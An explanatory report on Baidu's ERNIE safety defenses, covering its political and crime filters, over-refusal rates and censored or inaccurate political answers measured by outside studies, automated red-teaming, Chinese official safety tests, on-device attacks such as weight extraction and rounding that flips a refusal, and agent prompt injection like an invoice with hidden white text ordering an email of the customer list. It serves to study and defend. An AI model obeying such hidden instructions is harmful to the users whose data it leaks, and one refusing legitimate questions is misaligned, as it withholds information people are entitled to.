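Baidu suggests blocking suspicious network addresses and checking the "User-Agent", a line of text that identifies a browser. Attackers can get around both measures by renting new addresses and programming their bots to send a false User-Agent. A device fingerprint is harder to fake because it combines many details of a phone or computer. Limits on the number of requests slow down even attackers whose devices pass the fingerprint check.

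These measures also inconvenience honest users. People who share an office network can lose access because of one colleague, and everyone has to solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out. Baidu lists face recognition as a way to tell people from bots, which seems to conflict with its own advice, in the chapter on content, to avoid collecting unnecessary data.

### Why politics and crime go through the same filters

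Baidu's system handles both the student and the would-be arsonist with the same word rules, classifiers and output checks. One reason is that Article 4 of the Measures, which Gao quotes, covers subversion and violence in a single sentence. Engineers who have to comply with it therefore get one list of forbidden subjects, much like the one Baidu's moderators already used.

The technical task is also the same. The system has to recognize a certain kind of question before the model answers it freely, and then substitute another response. The software works in much the same way whether that response is a refusal or a paragraph about population policy.

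A tester can judge whether the chatbot should refuse to write a threatening letter by asking who would get hurt, but a red-line answer succeeds if it matches the approved position, even when the model's own answer would have been accurate and harmless. Techniques that help a classifier recognize a disguised request for help with arson can also help it recognize a disguised political question, so progress on one is likely to be progress on the other. The codes that programmers receive give a level of severity but no subject, so a developer who sees a "2" can't tell which kind of problem Baidu found.

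A company could give customers more control over the two. Alibaba Cloud lets users of its model platform switch individual moderation labels on or off, within the platform's core policies. Baidu's customers can add rules to the intervention system, but Baidu mentions no such switches in its white paper. Switches might appeal to a company abroad that wanted to keep its chatbot from helping arsonists but didn't need approved answers about population policy. A company with a public chatbot in mainland China would have less use for them, because the law there requires it to deal with both.

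## How does Baidu attack its own models to find faults?

Baidu's blue team looks for prompts that draw bad answers from a model and passes them to the engineers who build its defenses. In the early days of large models, people wrote these prompts by hand and read every answer. Baidu's August 2023 white paper describes a system that automates both steps. Baidu offers the system to customers as a service but reports no results from using it on ERNIE.

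### Writing the prompts

Baidu criticized handwritten tests because volunteers cost money to recruit, train and supervise, and can write only a limited number of prompts. It also said that volunteers tend to write about what they know, and that testing a new subject means starting again.

A program can write far more test prompts than people can, but most of them could be useless. Baidu wants each prompt to be readable, different in meaning from the others, and likely to draw a bad answer. The last two aims conflict because the easiest way for a program to raise its success rate is to make small changes to a prompt that already works. For example, it might request a threatening letter to a neighbor, then one to a landlord, then one to a dentist, and all three prompts would test the same weakness.

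The system starts with published collections of prompts that people have used to attack language models. Baidu doesn't name the collections, but it says it selects the most dangerous prompts from them. It also regularly gathers risky topics from sources such as social media, news reports and forums. Software extracts keywords from this material and links related ones.

One way to make new prompts is to turn an old one into a template and fill the gaps with other keywords. For example, "Write a letter threatening to burn down my neighbor's house" could become "Write a letter threatening to [act] my [person]'s [possession]". Twenty words for each gap would give 8,000 prompts, though some would not make sense, such as a threat to burn down a bicycle.

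The other way is to have a language model imitate examples, using a method called "stochastic few-shot" generation. The model sees a few examples ("few-shot"), which software picks at random each time ("stochastic"). The name comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), in which a model first wrote test questions without any examples. The researchers then collected questions that had drawn bad answers and put a random selection of them into the instructions for each new question. The random selection keeps the results varied, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five examples from a pool of 100.

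Baidu starts from published prompts, which saves a step, but the developer of the model being tested may have already trained it to refuse them.

Baidu also explains the method oddly. It says stochastic few-shot generation samples and recombines the model's "internal representations", but the 2022 method changes only the text given to the model. Baidu uses an "external" language model for this step, so the explanation is probably a mistake rather than a description of a different technique.

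Baidu doesn't describe a step where the system studies a failed prompt and improves it. Newer methods include such a step. *SIRAJ* (2025), which tests AI agents, gives the attacking model a record of how the agent behaved in earlier attempts so that the model can revise the test.

### Judging the answers

Baidu uses three methods to judge the answers. The simplest looks for stock phrases such as "Sorry" or "As an AI language model" and treats any answer containing one as a refusal, and therefore as safe. The second uses a language model, such as Google's BERT, fine-tuned on answers that people have labeled as risky or safe. The third sends both the question and the answer to several large language models and asks them to assess the risk.

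Phrase matching is fast but unreliable, because a chatbot can apologize and then do what the user asked. It also misses safe answers that aren't refusals, such as Baidu's prepared replies to red-line questions.

Baidu reports that the large language models also sometimes confused the question with the answer, which caused false alarms. They gave their verdicts in varying formats, which made automatic processing difficult. They often flagged answers that took the correct position (立场正确) only because those answers touched on an unsafe subject. In response, Baidu gave the models a set pattern for analyzing risk and had them reason step by step before reaching a verdict. It says this helped, but gives no error rates from before or after.

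The system then turns each verdict into a 1 for "risky" or a 0 for "safe" and combines them in a weighted vote. Users can change the weights, and Baidu doesn't publish its own. Suppose they are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the system flags any answer that scores more than 0.5. A user asks how investigators recognize arson, and the chatbot gives a sound answer:

| Method | Weight | Vote | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
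| Phrase matching | 0.2 | 1 (no refusal found) | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Large language models | 0.4 | 1 (dangerous topic) | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 0.6 |

The system wrongly flags the answer, although the classifier got it right. Raising the limit to 0.7 would clear it, but would also clear every harmful answer that only the classifier had missed. The votes are the same in both cases, so no limit can separate them.

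Adjusting the weights may also have less effect than it seems to. With the weights above, any two methods outvote the third, just as they would with equal weights. If the large language models had a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the large language models' vote would decide every case.

False alarms matter because the engineers use flagged answers to improve the filters. If they treat the arson answer as a fault and correct it, the chatbot becomes less useful without becoming safer.

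### A report with the numbers left blank

At the end of a test, the customer receives a report with the methods, test questions, measurements and advice on improvements. The white paper's targets for this report cover the size of the test set, the number of new risky words found each day, the number of test items built from them, and the number of risks discovered. It prints "xx" in place of every figure, perhaps because Baidu meant to agree on the figures with each customer.

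All these targets measure how much work the testers do. None measures the share of prompts that drew a bad answer, which a customer would probably most want to know. The target for risks discovered is particularly strange, since testers could miss it because the model was safe, or meet it by sending more prompts to an unsafe one.

Baidu tries to write prompts that make the model fail, so the model should fail on them much more often than on ordinary questions. A failure rate would therefore be useful mainly for comparing models, or versions of one model, on the same prompts.

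Baidu still sells this kind of testing. In 2025, Baidu Tech Salon advertised "high-quality datasets", an automated judging model and precise reports, but again gave no figures. Baidu also sells the filters that a customer with a bad report would need, so it has an interest in finding faults as well as fixing them.

### The official test

The Chinese authorities have published the numbers that Baidu left out. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003. It turns the Interim Measures into a test that providers carry out before they register a public service. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, published as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), builds on TC260-003 and took effect on 1 November 2025.

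Baidu helped to draft both documents. Both also list a Bao Chenfu among the main drafters, probably the X-Lab researcher of that name.

| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for testing content | At least 2,000 | At least 2,000, covering every language and medium the service offers |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 500 |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 500 | At least 500 |
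| Content checks, each on at least 1,000 questions | One by people, one by keywords, one by a classifier | One by people, one by software |
| Pass mark in each content check | 90% | 90% |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | At least 95% of 300 or more | At least 95% of 300 or more |
| Refusals of questions it should not refuse | At most 5% of 300 or more | At most 5% of 300 or more |

In the content checks, an answer passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Seventeen of these concern "socialist core values" and discrimination, and each must have at least 50 questions. The other 14, which include copyright infringement and violations of privacy, need only 20 each. Providers should update the questions at least once a month.

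In TC260-003, the pass mark and the refusal limits were requirements, but the minimum sizes of most question banks were only recommendations. In the 2025 standard, the 90% mark is in the main text, while the sample sizes and refusal limits are in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text's only rule on refusals is that providers refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to get illegal content, and answer everything else.

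Under TC260-003, a provider can test its own model or hire someone else to test it. The people responsible for the company, for the safety assessment and for the legal part of that assessment must sign the report of an in-house test. A provider that misses a requirement must describe what it has done and how it plans to comply, and the report then concludes that the provider has "partially met" the requirements.

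Both documents apply the pass mark to the model's unprocessed output. A filter that removes forbidden words from the finished answer therefore can't raise the score, and Baidu's prepared answers probably don't count either, because the model doesn't write them. ERNIE's score should mainly reflect how well Baidu cleaned the training data and trained the model to prefer safe answers. Users could see a smaller share of bad answers than the test measures, since the filters run afterwards.

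The questions that test for unnecessary refusals have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse to talk about politics. This fits Baidu's earlier decision to prepare answers to common red-line questions instead of refusing them. The student's question about the one-child policy could easily be one of the test questions. A vague summary of China's population policy would count as an answer even if the student learned nothing from it, because the test only measures whether the model refuses.

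### What a pass mark does not measure

A model can give 100 bad answers in a check of 1,000 questions and still pass. Those answers could all be about the same few subjects, because the score is an average over all the questions. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on promoting terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and a model that answered all 25 badly but made no other mistakes would still score 97.5%.

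The mark also says little about a person who keeps trying. If a model fails on 2% of attempts, it scores about 98% and passes comfortably. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 50 is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

or about 64%. For a model that only just reaches the 90% mark, ten attempts give about the same chance. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than this, while one who keeps sending variations of a prompt that the filter recognizes will do worse.

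A separate rule in TC260-003 partly dealt with repeated attempts by requiring providers to take measures such as suspending service for a user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in one day. At a 2% success rate, five attempts have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker would need ten accounts or ten days to make 50 attempts. But the rule works only when the system recognizes the attempts, and fake accounts weaken it. The 2025 standard drops the fixed numbers and lets providers set and announce their own limits.

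A high score may also mean that the model was improved using the test questions. The 2025 standard suggests keeping a bank of questions that can elicit risky answers, using them to improve the model, and then testing it again. This is sensible, and the blue team's prompts would suit it well. But the rules for building the question banks don't prevent the same question from appearing in both the practice material and the official test, and monthly updates help only if the new questions are really different.

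A question bank larger than the official minimum of 2,000 would make memorization harder. *S-Eval Leaderboard*, which ranks language models by safety, describes a benchmark with up to 10,000 basic prompts and 100,000 attack prompts in each language. But size alone is not enough, because 100,000 prompts could still test only a few weaknesses.

### The blue team's own criticism

Gao of the blue team cites the 90% mark but also criticizes the usual tests for more than their narrow focus on content compliance. Testers relied on large, fixed sets of old questions, did much of the work by hand, and were slow to add new kinds of attack. The tools usually worked only with models that other programs could reach directly, so people had to step in when a chatbot was available only through an app's graphical interface.

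Gao doesn't say whose tests these were, but some of the criticism applies to Baidu's 2023 system, which tested content and looked only at the model's answers. The system regularly collected new topics, so its questions could keep up with the news, but a question that applies an old method of attack to a recent scandal tests only whether the filter covers that scandal. The system took its templates from existing dangerous prompts, so it could use a new method only after someone had supplied examples of it.

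Gao's solution keeps the attack templates separate from the test questions. When someone discovers a new way to disguise a request, staff can add it once and combine it with every question. The questions come from standard test sets, new attacks, current events and the team's own work. Gao's examples of new material include false military reports and, for privacy tests, personal details such as names and bank card numbers. The team also built a way to connect its tests to different kinds of chatbot, so that people have to run fewer tests by hand.

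*M3-SafetyBench*, a paper by 杨, 程 and other researchers outside Baidu, similarly argues that existing safety benchmarks often concentrate on one kind of attack or a narrow range of tasks. It proposes a benchmark for Chinese models that tests "functional safety" as well as content.

### Attacking the application around the model

The usual tests also leave out the application around the model. For example, a travel company's developer might let an assistant open any booking and rely on the model to open only those of the person asking. The assistant's answers could all pass a content test as polite and harmless, but a user who talks it into opening someone else's booking can see when that person will be away from home. Training the model to be more careful would make this less likely, but the proper fix is for the booking system to check who is asking.

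The blue team looks for flaws like this one, including the kinds that led to the stolen logins and leaked data in Gao's demonstrations. It also looks for flaws that let an attacker send requests in another user's name.

The model makes such flaws harder to find. The same input usually triggers a fault in an ordinary website every time, but a language model may refuse a request once and carry it out the next time. Gao warns that testers can overlook real flaws because they may not show up in normal conversation. If the travel assistant refuses nine times out of ten, a tester who tries only once will probably conclude that the bookings are safe.

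The blue team therefore starts by using an automated platform to find ways of phrasing prompts that the model tends to accept, then reuses them to test whether the surrounding software handles the model's output safely. The first step resembles a search for jailbreaks, but a successful prompt is only a means of reaching the software behind the model. If the model refuses, the test may never have reached that software, so a refusal doesn't prove that the software is secure.

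The official test hardly covers this. The 2025 standard requires providers to monitor inputs for injection attacks and data theft, and to check their software regularly for vulnerabilities. But the suggested assessment of these duties is a review of the provider's documents, records and logs. An assessor could therefore confirm that the travel company had a security policy without testing whether the assistant would reveal someone else's booking.

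## How well do ERNIE's defenses hold up in outside tests?

Outsiders have published little about how well ERNIE's defenses work. The most detailed measurement is of the 2023 ERNIE Bot and covers only political questions. The chatbot refused to answer about a third of them. There is much less evidence on jailbreaks and harmful requests.

### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They wrote 145 questions, all of the form "Please tell me about...", and took the subjects from events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015.

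The list includes the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, the Dalai Lama and the mass detentions in Xinjiang. It also has 30 less sensitive subjects, such as the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and China's law against domestic violence. Pan and Xu confirmed that these were less sensitive by checking that information about them was available on Baidu's search engine, which censors its results.

The researchers questioned ERNIE Bot in Chinese through its programming interface, but didn't say exactly which version they used. They gave each model the whole list many times, in a new random order each time. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it was under 100 characters long and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". The program's results matched the judgments of people and of language models more than 90% of the time.

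They also counted replies that were "completely inaccurate", meaning that they left out the key facts. A reply about the reporter Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese, averaged over the settings tested:

| Model | Year | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
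| DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| ERNIE Bot (China) | 2023 | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 2023 | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-4 (US) | 2023 | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o (US) | 2025 | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 (US) | 2023 | 0% | 7% |

ERNIE Bot refused about 46 of the 145 questions, or 32%. The Chinese models refused the less sensitive questions less often, so ERNIE Bot's refusal rate on the other 115 must have been higher than 32%. It was at most about 40%, the rate if all 46 refusals were among those 115.

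The refusal rate hardly changed with the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Pan and Xu report 31.7% at the lowest setting and 32% at the two higher ones. The small gap between ERNIE Bot and DeepSeek could easily come from the choice of questions, so the study doesn't show which was stricter.

Refusal rate alone is also a poor way to rank the models, because BaiChuan refused far more often than DeepSeek but was completely inaccurate far less often. If the refusal and inaccuracy rates are both shares of all replies, as they seem to be, ERNIE Bot failed to give the key facts about half the time, compared with 7% for GPT-3.5.

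### Short answers and wrong ones

Pan and Xu describe three kinds of completely inaccurate reply, with examples from unnamed Chinese models. One reply disputed the question, stating that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Another, to a question about internet censorship, left out the blocking system known as the Great Firewall. A third was an invented biography that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

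The invented biography is arguably worse than a refusal, because a reader who has never heard of Liu has no reason to look further. But it's hard to tell whether a developer caused such an error on purpose. Models also make things up when they have learned too little about a subject, and the American models got some of these questions completely wrong too.

The accuracy figures are less reliable than the refusal figures. The method matched human judgments only 83% of the time, so ERNIE Bot's 18% could be off by a fair amount. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is more reliable, unless the method made more mistakes with one model than with the other.

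When Pan and Xu excluded refusals, ERNIE Bot's answers were the shortest of any model's, averaging about 250 characters compared with more than 500 for GPT-3.5. Part of this was the chatbot's style, since its answers on the 30 less sensitive subjects were also short, at about 320 characters. But that is 30% longer than its average for the whole list, while GPT-3.5's answers on those subjects were only about 6% longer than its own average. ERNIE Bot apparently gave shorter answers when a subject was sensitive, even when it didn't refuse.

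On the less sensitive subjects, ERNIE's answers were about as long as those of Meta's Llama 2, which gives no sign that political filtering cut them short. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* similarly found that censorship had restricted what China's leading models could say without stopping them from answering open-ended questions well. Both findings are now dated, and length is only a rough measure of quality.

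### Was it the law?

The Chinese models refused questions about democratic movements most often. They also often refused questions about ethnic issues, such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans, but rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders, government policy or historical disasters. The order of topics varied slightly between models.

This pattern fits what Baidu wrote in 2023 about preparing approved answers on national leaders and the political system. A chatbot can repeat the official account of Xi Jinping's career, but hardly any such account exists of an imprisoned dissident's life. But Pan and Xu's figures can't show whether ERNIE Bot used prepared answers, and the results were much the same for models from companies that may have had no such system.

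Pan and Xu considered whether the models refused simply because they had learned from censored Chinese text. If so, they should have refused much more often in Chinese than in English. The Chinese models tested in both languages did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu did not test ERNIE Bot in English, so this is only indirect evidence about ERNIE.

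The ChatGLM version tested, which refused least among the Chinese models, was released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. This is only weak evidence that the rules increased refusals, since ChatGLM is a single early model and also came out of a university. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals. For ERNIE, Baidu's own documents provide some of the missing evidence because they describe filters built to follow the Interim Measures, but it is still unknown how many of the 46 refusals came from these filters.

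American models also refuse some political questions. Fortune (2026) reported that the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested ten models from six companies. Testers in Australia asked the same political questions about ten countries, five of which have restrictive speech laws. American models sometimes behaved as if those laws applied to users abroad. DeepSeek was the only Chinese company in the test, so the results provide no evidence about ERNIE itself.

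### What happens in the app

Pan and Xu also tried some of the chatbots by hand and found censorship at the reply, conversation and account levels. In ERNIE Bot's app, certain questions prompted a message suggesting that the user change the subject and start a new conversation. The app then erased the old conversation from the user's history.

This matches Baidu's instructions to programmers, which include codes for ending a conversation and removing text from the screen. It is also harsher than a refusal, because a student who had spent an hour getting help with a history essay could lose all of that help by asking one forbidden question.

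The 32% figure covers only refused replies, so it leaves out this part of the system. The app may have refused more questions than the programming interface, or refused the same ones and punished the user more.

### Jailbreaks and harmful requests

*MasterKey* (2023), a study of jailbreaks on several chatbots, left ERNIE Bot out of its trial of existing jailbreak prompts because few such prompts were available in Chinese and repeated failed attempts got the researchers' accounts suspended. Such suspensions make outside testing harder. They are some evidence that Baidu's account controls worked in 2023, but they don't show how often an attempt succeeded.

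Results for other chatbots don't show how vulnerable ERNIE Bot was either, because they varied widely. In the same trial, the prompts worked 21% of the time on GPT-3.5 but less than 1% of the time on Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat.

According to news reports, ERNIE Bot was among the products with fewer flaws in a public vulnerability test in China in 2025. This is weak evidence in ERNIE's favor, because the number of flaws found depends on how many people search, how long they search and what the organizers accept as a flaw. The count may also include ordinary software faults, which have little to do with whether the model would comply with a harmful request.

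Chinese developers seldom publish safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Baidu, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to a specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The article doesn't give separate figures for Baidu. The companies may have run private tests, and Chinese law requires an assessment before many public services open, but outsiders can't learn much from unpublished results.

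DeepSeek opened itself to more scrutiny than is usual for a Chinese developer by commissioning an outside evaluation of its V4 Pro model, published in November as Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. However, a developer that expected a bad result might not commission such a test.

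Concordia AI also runs a platform that tracks risks across many developers' models. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This trend describes leading models as a group, and any one of them could have moved in the opposite direction.

### Is ERNIE stricter about politics or about crime?

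Pan and Xu's results don't show how ERNIE handles requests for help with a crime, because their list contains none. Researchers have been interested in the political side of Chinese chatbots. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, for instance, also gave identical prompts to ERNIE Bot, its Chinese competitors DeepSeek and Doubao, and Western models.

Comparing the 32% with another study's refusal rate for harmful requests would not help much. If ERNIE refused 90% of requests for help with crimes, it would look far stricter about crime, but Pan and Xu's list includes questions about a novel and a law against domestic violence, which hardly any developer would want a chatbot to refuse. Adding equally mild questions about crime, such as how investigators recognize arson, would also lower the 90%.

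A fair comparison would therefore need to put mild and serious questions on both subjects to the same version of ERNIE through the same interface. The mild questions matter most, because a high refusal rate on questions about arson investigation or the history of a protest would show that the filters also block legitimate questions. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should refuse to help an arsonist, so a high refusal rate on those requests is a good result.

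It is also hard to define success. For Baidu, the defense works if ERNIE Bot refuses to discuss a dissident. It also works if the chatbot gives an approved paragraph that leaves out the dissident's arrest, though Pan and Xu would count that answer as completely inaccurate. An accurate answer might mean that the filter failed, or that Baidu decided to allow it. Pan and Xu's results measure how much users could learn from ERNIE Bot, not how often it broke Baidu's rules.

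### Why results conflict

Two careful tests can disagree about the same model because they use different judges. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of judging replies from two of Meta's models after the same automated attack. Most of them agreed with people that there was little difference between the two models. Two did not:

| Judge | Successful attacks on Llama 2 | Successful attacks on Llama 3 |
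|---|---|---|
| People | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 looks safer when judged only by the HarmBench classifier, and less safe when judged only by OpenAI's filter. The classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly ones that had produced fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's filter flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that people had not counted as successful attacks. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, so the filter seems to have reacted to the subject of the request. Judging by the percentages, it flagged about 40 replies in all, of which about six were successful attacks.

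Baidu reported the same kind of mistake in its own automated tests. The opposite mistake is also common, because a model can agree to a harmful request and then write something useless. *JailMeter* (2026) addresses this by judging only the parts of a reply that bear on the original request. Its judgments matched human labels on 97% of 330 replies that were not refusals.

Large differences are more trustworthy. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, a second attack worked far better than the first under all eight judging methods, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. The difference between ERNIE Bot's 32% and GPT-3.5's 0% is also large, so it probably doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

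Test results also depend on the questions. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *JailBench* that Chinese-language benchmarks had generally failed to expose models' weaknesses, so they built a harder one that includes jailbreak techniques. The same model could do well on an older test and badly on theirs. The format of the questions can also affect results. 杨 and colleagues combine open-ended questions with multiple-choice ones, and a model that picks the safe option from a list may still write something harmful when it has to compose its own answer.

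Results also depend on how testers access the model. Someone who downloads ERNIE's weights tests only what the model learned in training. The API adds Baidu's filters, and the app can also close conversations and suspend accounts. The same model could therefore be correctly rated weak in one study and strong in another.

Finally, a test result may be out of date before it is published, because Baidu can update a word list within hours without renaming the model. Pan and Xu's study came out more than two years after they questioned ERNIE Bot, and Baidu has since replaced the model several times. They published all 145 questions for other researchers to use, which makes it easy to repeat the test on a current ERNIE but also lets any developer prepare answers in advance.

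## What changes when the model runs on a phone, acts as an agent or is free to download?

Three of ERNIE's five defenses are programs that run beside the model: the prepared answers, the prompt classifier and the filter on finished text. They protect Baidu's chatbot because every question and answer passes through Baidu's servers, where Baidu can also suspend an account or change a word list within hours. When the model runs on a phone, the user can disconnect the phone or tamper with its software. An agent also carries out tasks, so checking its text is not enough. People who download a model's weights can run it without any of Baidu's programs.

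### Filters that fit on a phone

In October 2025, the phone maker Vivo named Baidu Security its best security technology partner for a product that protects language models running on phones. Vivo had now recognized Baidu Security three years in a row, according to Baidu Tech Salon. The award suggests that Vivo was satisfied, but Baidu Tech Salon gives no test results for the product.

Memory is scarce on a phone. Vivo tried models with 13 billion and 7 billion parameters in 2023, according to vice president Zhou Wei, cited by 环球网. The 7-billion model took up 3.5 gigabytes and seriously slowed the phones. Vivo's main phone model for 2025 has 3 billion parameters and needs 2 gigabytes.

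Any filter has to fit in the phone's remaining memory. A filter the size of the 7-billion-parameter model would need more memory than the assistant it was checking. One with 0.3 billion parameters, like the smallest ERNIE 4.5 model, would need only about 150 megabytes at the same compression, but it would be worse at interpreting text. Baidu supplies small filters that work offline, partly because official rules require checks even when the phone has no connection.

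The product also includes more demanding checks, some of which probably run on a server. One rewrites a question using context from earlier in the conversation. For example, a user might ask how investigators recognize arson and then ask, "How would someone avoid that?" The second question looks harmless by itself, but it is much easier to classify when rewritten as "How would an arsonist avoid leaving evidence?" Another check looks for role-play, which could catch the user who asks for a novel in order to get a burglar's instructions.

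Baidu's product can also receive new rules, upload logs, switch off AI features and shut down with one click. These functions restore some of the control a company has over its own server, but they need a connection and software that nobody has tampered with. Zhou named privacy as an advantage of running a model on the phone, but logs containing people's questions would reduce that privacy. Baidu Tech Salon does not specify what the logs contain.

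### A copy for the attacker

Running the model on a phone also gives attackers a copy of it. Baidu Tech Salon acknowledges that they may recover its parameters by reverse engineering. They could then calculate its gradient and use white-box attacks, the kind X-Lab wrote most of AdvBox for. They could also try prompts day and night without an account that Baidu might suspend. A prompt that worked on one phone would probably work on every phone with the same model and filters until an update.

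Compression can help an attacker. To make a model smaller, developers store its weights less precisely, and this rounding can change a close decision. Suppose a model adds up four weights, 0.34, 0.34, −0.26 and −0.36, and refuses a request if the total is above zero. The total is 0.06, so it refuses. Rounded to the nearest tenth, the same weights add up to −0.1, and the model complies. Rounding doesn't change the result for requests whose totals are far from zero, but an attacker looks for requests whose totals are close to it.

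Sensitive text can also remain in the phone's memory after a conversation ends. Someone who gains control of the phone might read it without having to trick the model.

### An agent acts as well as answers

Vivo built its 3-billion-parameter model with agents in mind, according to 环球网's *vivo宣布AI战略“个人化”*. The best-known agent software in China in 2026 was OpenClaw, an open-source program nicknamed "the lobster". It connects a language model to messaging services such as WeChat and lets the model run commands, open files and operate a browser.

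The authorities issued two warnings about OpenClaw within three days in March 2026. AIIA, China's AI industry alliance, issued its own warning the same week and later published a guide to deploying OpenClaw and similar agents. Baidu was one of the guide's eight main drafters, along with Tencent, Huawei and the research institute CAICT. The listed experts include a Bao Chenfu, probably the Baidu researcher who also worked on the official safety test. Nothing in the guide shows who wrote which part, so its advice is not necessarily Baidu's own.

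According to AIIA, agents extend the danger from content to operating computers, moving data and conducting business. Content filters miss much of this added danger. In a hypothetical example, a shop owner tells an agent, "Pay the invoices in this folder," and one invoice contains an instruction in white text to email the shop's customer list to a stranger. A filter that looks for politics, pornography or violence would not stop the owner's request or the email, because the wording of both is harmless.

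AIIA wants providers to monitor an agent's inputs and outputs, and it counts actions as outputs, so this goes further than checking answers. But its examples of inputs are the user's questions and instructions, not documents like the invoice that contained the dangerous line. AIIA does warn elsewhere about commands hidden in text, so a careful provider would check documents too.

Agents can also do damage when nobody attacks them. A person's wording, the model's interpretation and the tool's action may not match, and a deletion or a payment can be hard to undo. Long tasks make this more likely. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 steps is

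$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

or 18%. The agent can also get stuck in a loop, calling the same tool again and again and running up a bill.

Several agents working together create a further danger, which AIIA calls cascading loss of control. Suppose one agent reads incoming mail and another makes payments. An attacker who cannot reach the payment agent may still be able to trick the mail agent. If the payment agent trusts requests from the mail agent, the attacker can use the mail agent to spend money, even though it has no access to the bank.

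### What a sandbox stops

A sandbox is a closed environment with its own files and limited access to the network. An agent inside it can make a mess without touching the rest of the computer. It cannot do useful work, however, unless someone gives it access to the things it is supposed to work on. The shop owner's agent needs the invoices, an email account and some way to pay:

| Hidden command in the invoice | Does a sandbox stop it? | What else could help |
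|---|---|---|
| Delete the owner's family photos | Yes, if they are outside the sandbox | Backups |
| Look for other computers on the shop's network | Yes, if the sandbox blocks that network | Separate networks |
| Delete the other invoices | No, if the agent may change the folder | Read-only access |
| Email the customer list to a stranger | No, if the agent can open the list and send mail | A list of approved recipients |
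| Pay a false supplier | No, if the agent can make payments | The owner's approval of each payment |

The last three commands abuse access that the owner granted on purpose. A flaw in the sandbox could also let the agent out, and then the first two commands would succeed as well.

AIIA therefore treats the sandbox as one measure among several. It recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires, keeping lists of approved tools and turning dangerous tools off by default. A person should confirm before the agent changes important files, transfers money or sends sensitive data. Companies should keep important logs for at least six months and appoint someone who can stop the agent, cancel its passwords and isolate the machine. They should also test that a canceled key no longer works.

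Human approval is the most direct protection against the false payment, but it depends on what the owner sees. "Pay invoice 14?" is easy to approve without thinking. Showing the payee's name and account number, taken from the payment system and not from the agent's summary, would give the owner a chance to notice the fraud. Asking about every trivial action would make fraud harder to catch, because people soon learn to click "yes". AIIA's advice to rank operations by risk could help if companies ask for approval only of high-risk ones.

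The guide makes individual users directly responsible for the consequences of what their agents do, whereas the Interim Measures make the provider of a public chatbot responsible for the chatbot's content as if the provider were its publisher. Several of the guide's drafters develop AI models or sell cloud services, so they have an interest in how responsibility is divided between companies and users. AIIA also tells readers to choose the measures that suit them, and its checklist has no pass mark. A company could complete the checklist without testing how its agent handles a malicious document, such as an invoice with hidden instructions.

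### Which defenses come with the download

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used to call open-source AI a "wealth trap", according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). But in June 2025 Baidu open-sourced the ten ERNIE 4.5 models, with 0.3 billion to 424 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *Baidu open sources ERNIE 4.5 series models including multimodal MoE architecture* (2025). In November 2026 it published the weights of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base and then of Flash Preview.

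Published weights keep only the defenses that Baidu applied during training. The table assumes that Baidu used all five lines of defense for ERNIE 5.5, which it has not confirmed:

| Line of defense | Baidu's own service | Flash Preview weights | Flash Base weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prepared answers and word rules | Yes | No | No |
| Prompt classifier | Yes | No | No |
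| Training to prefer safe answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Filter on finished text | Yes | No | No |

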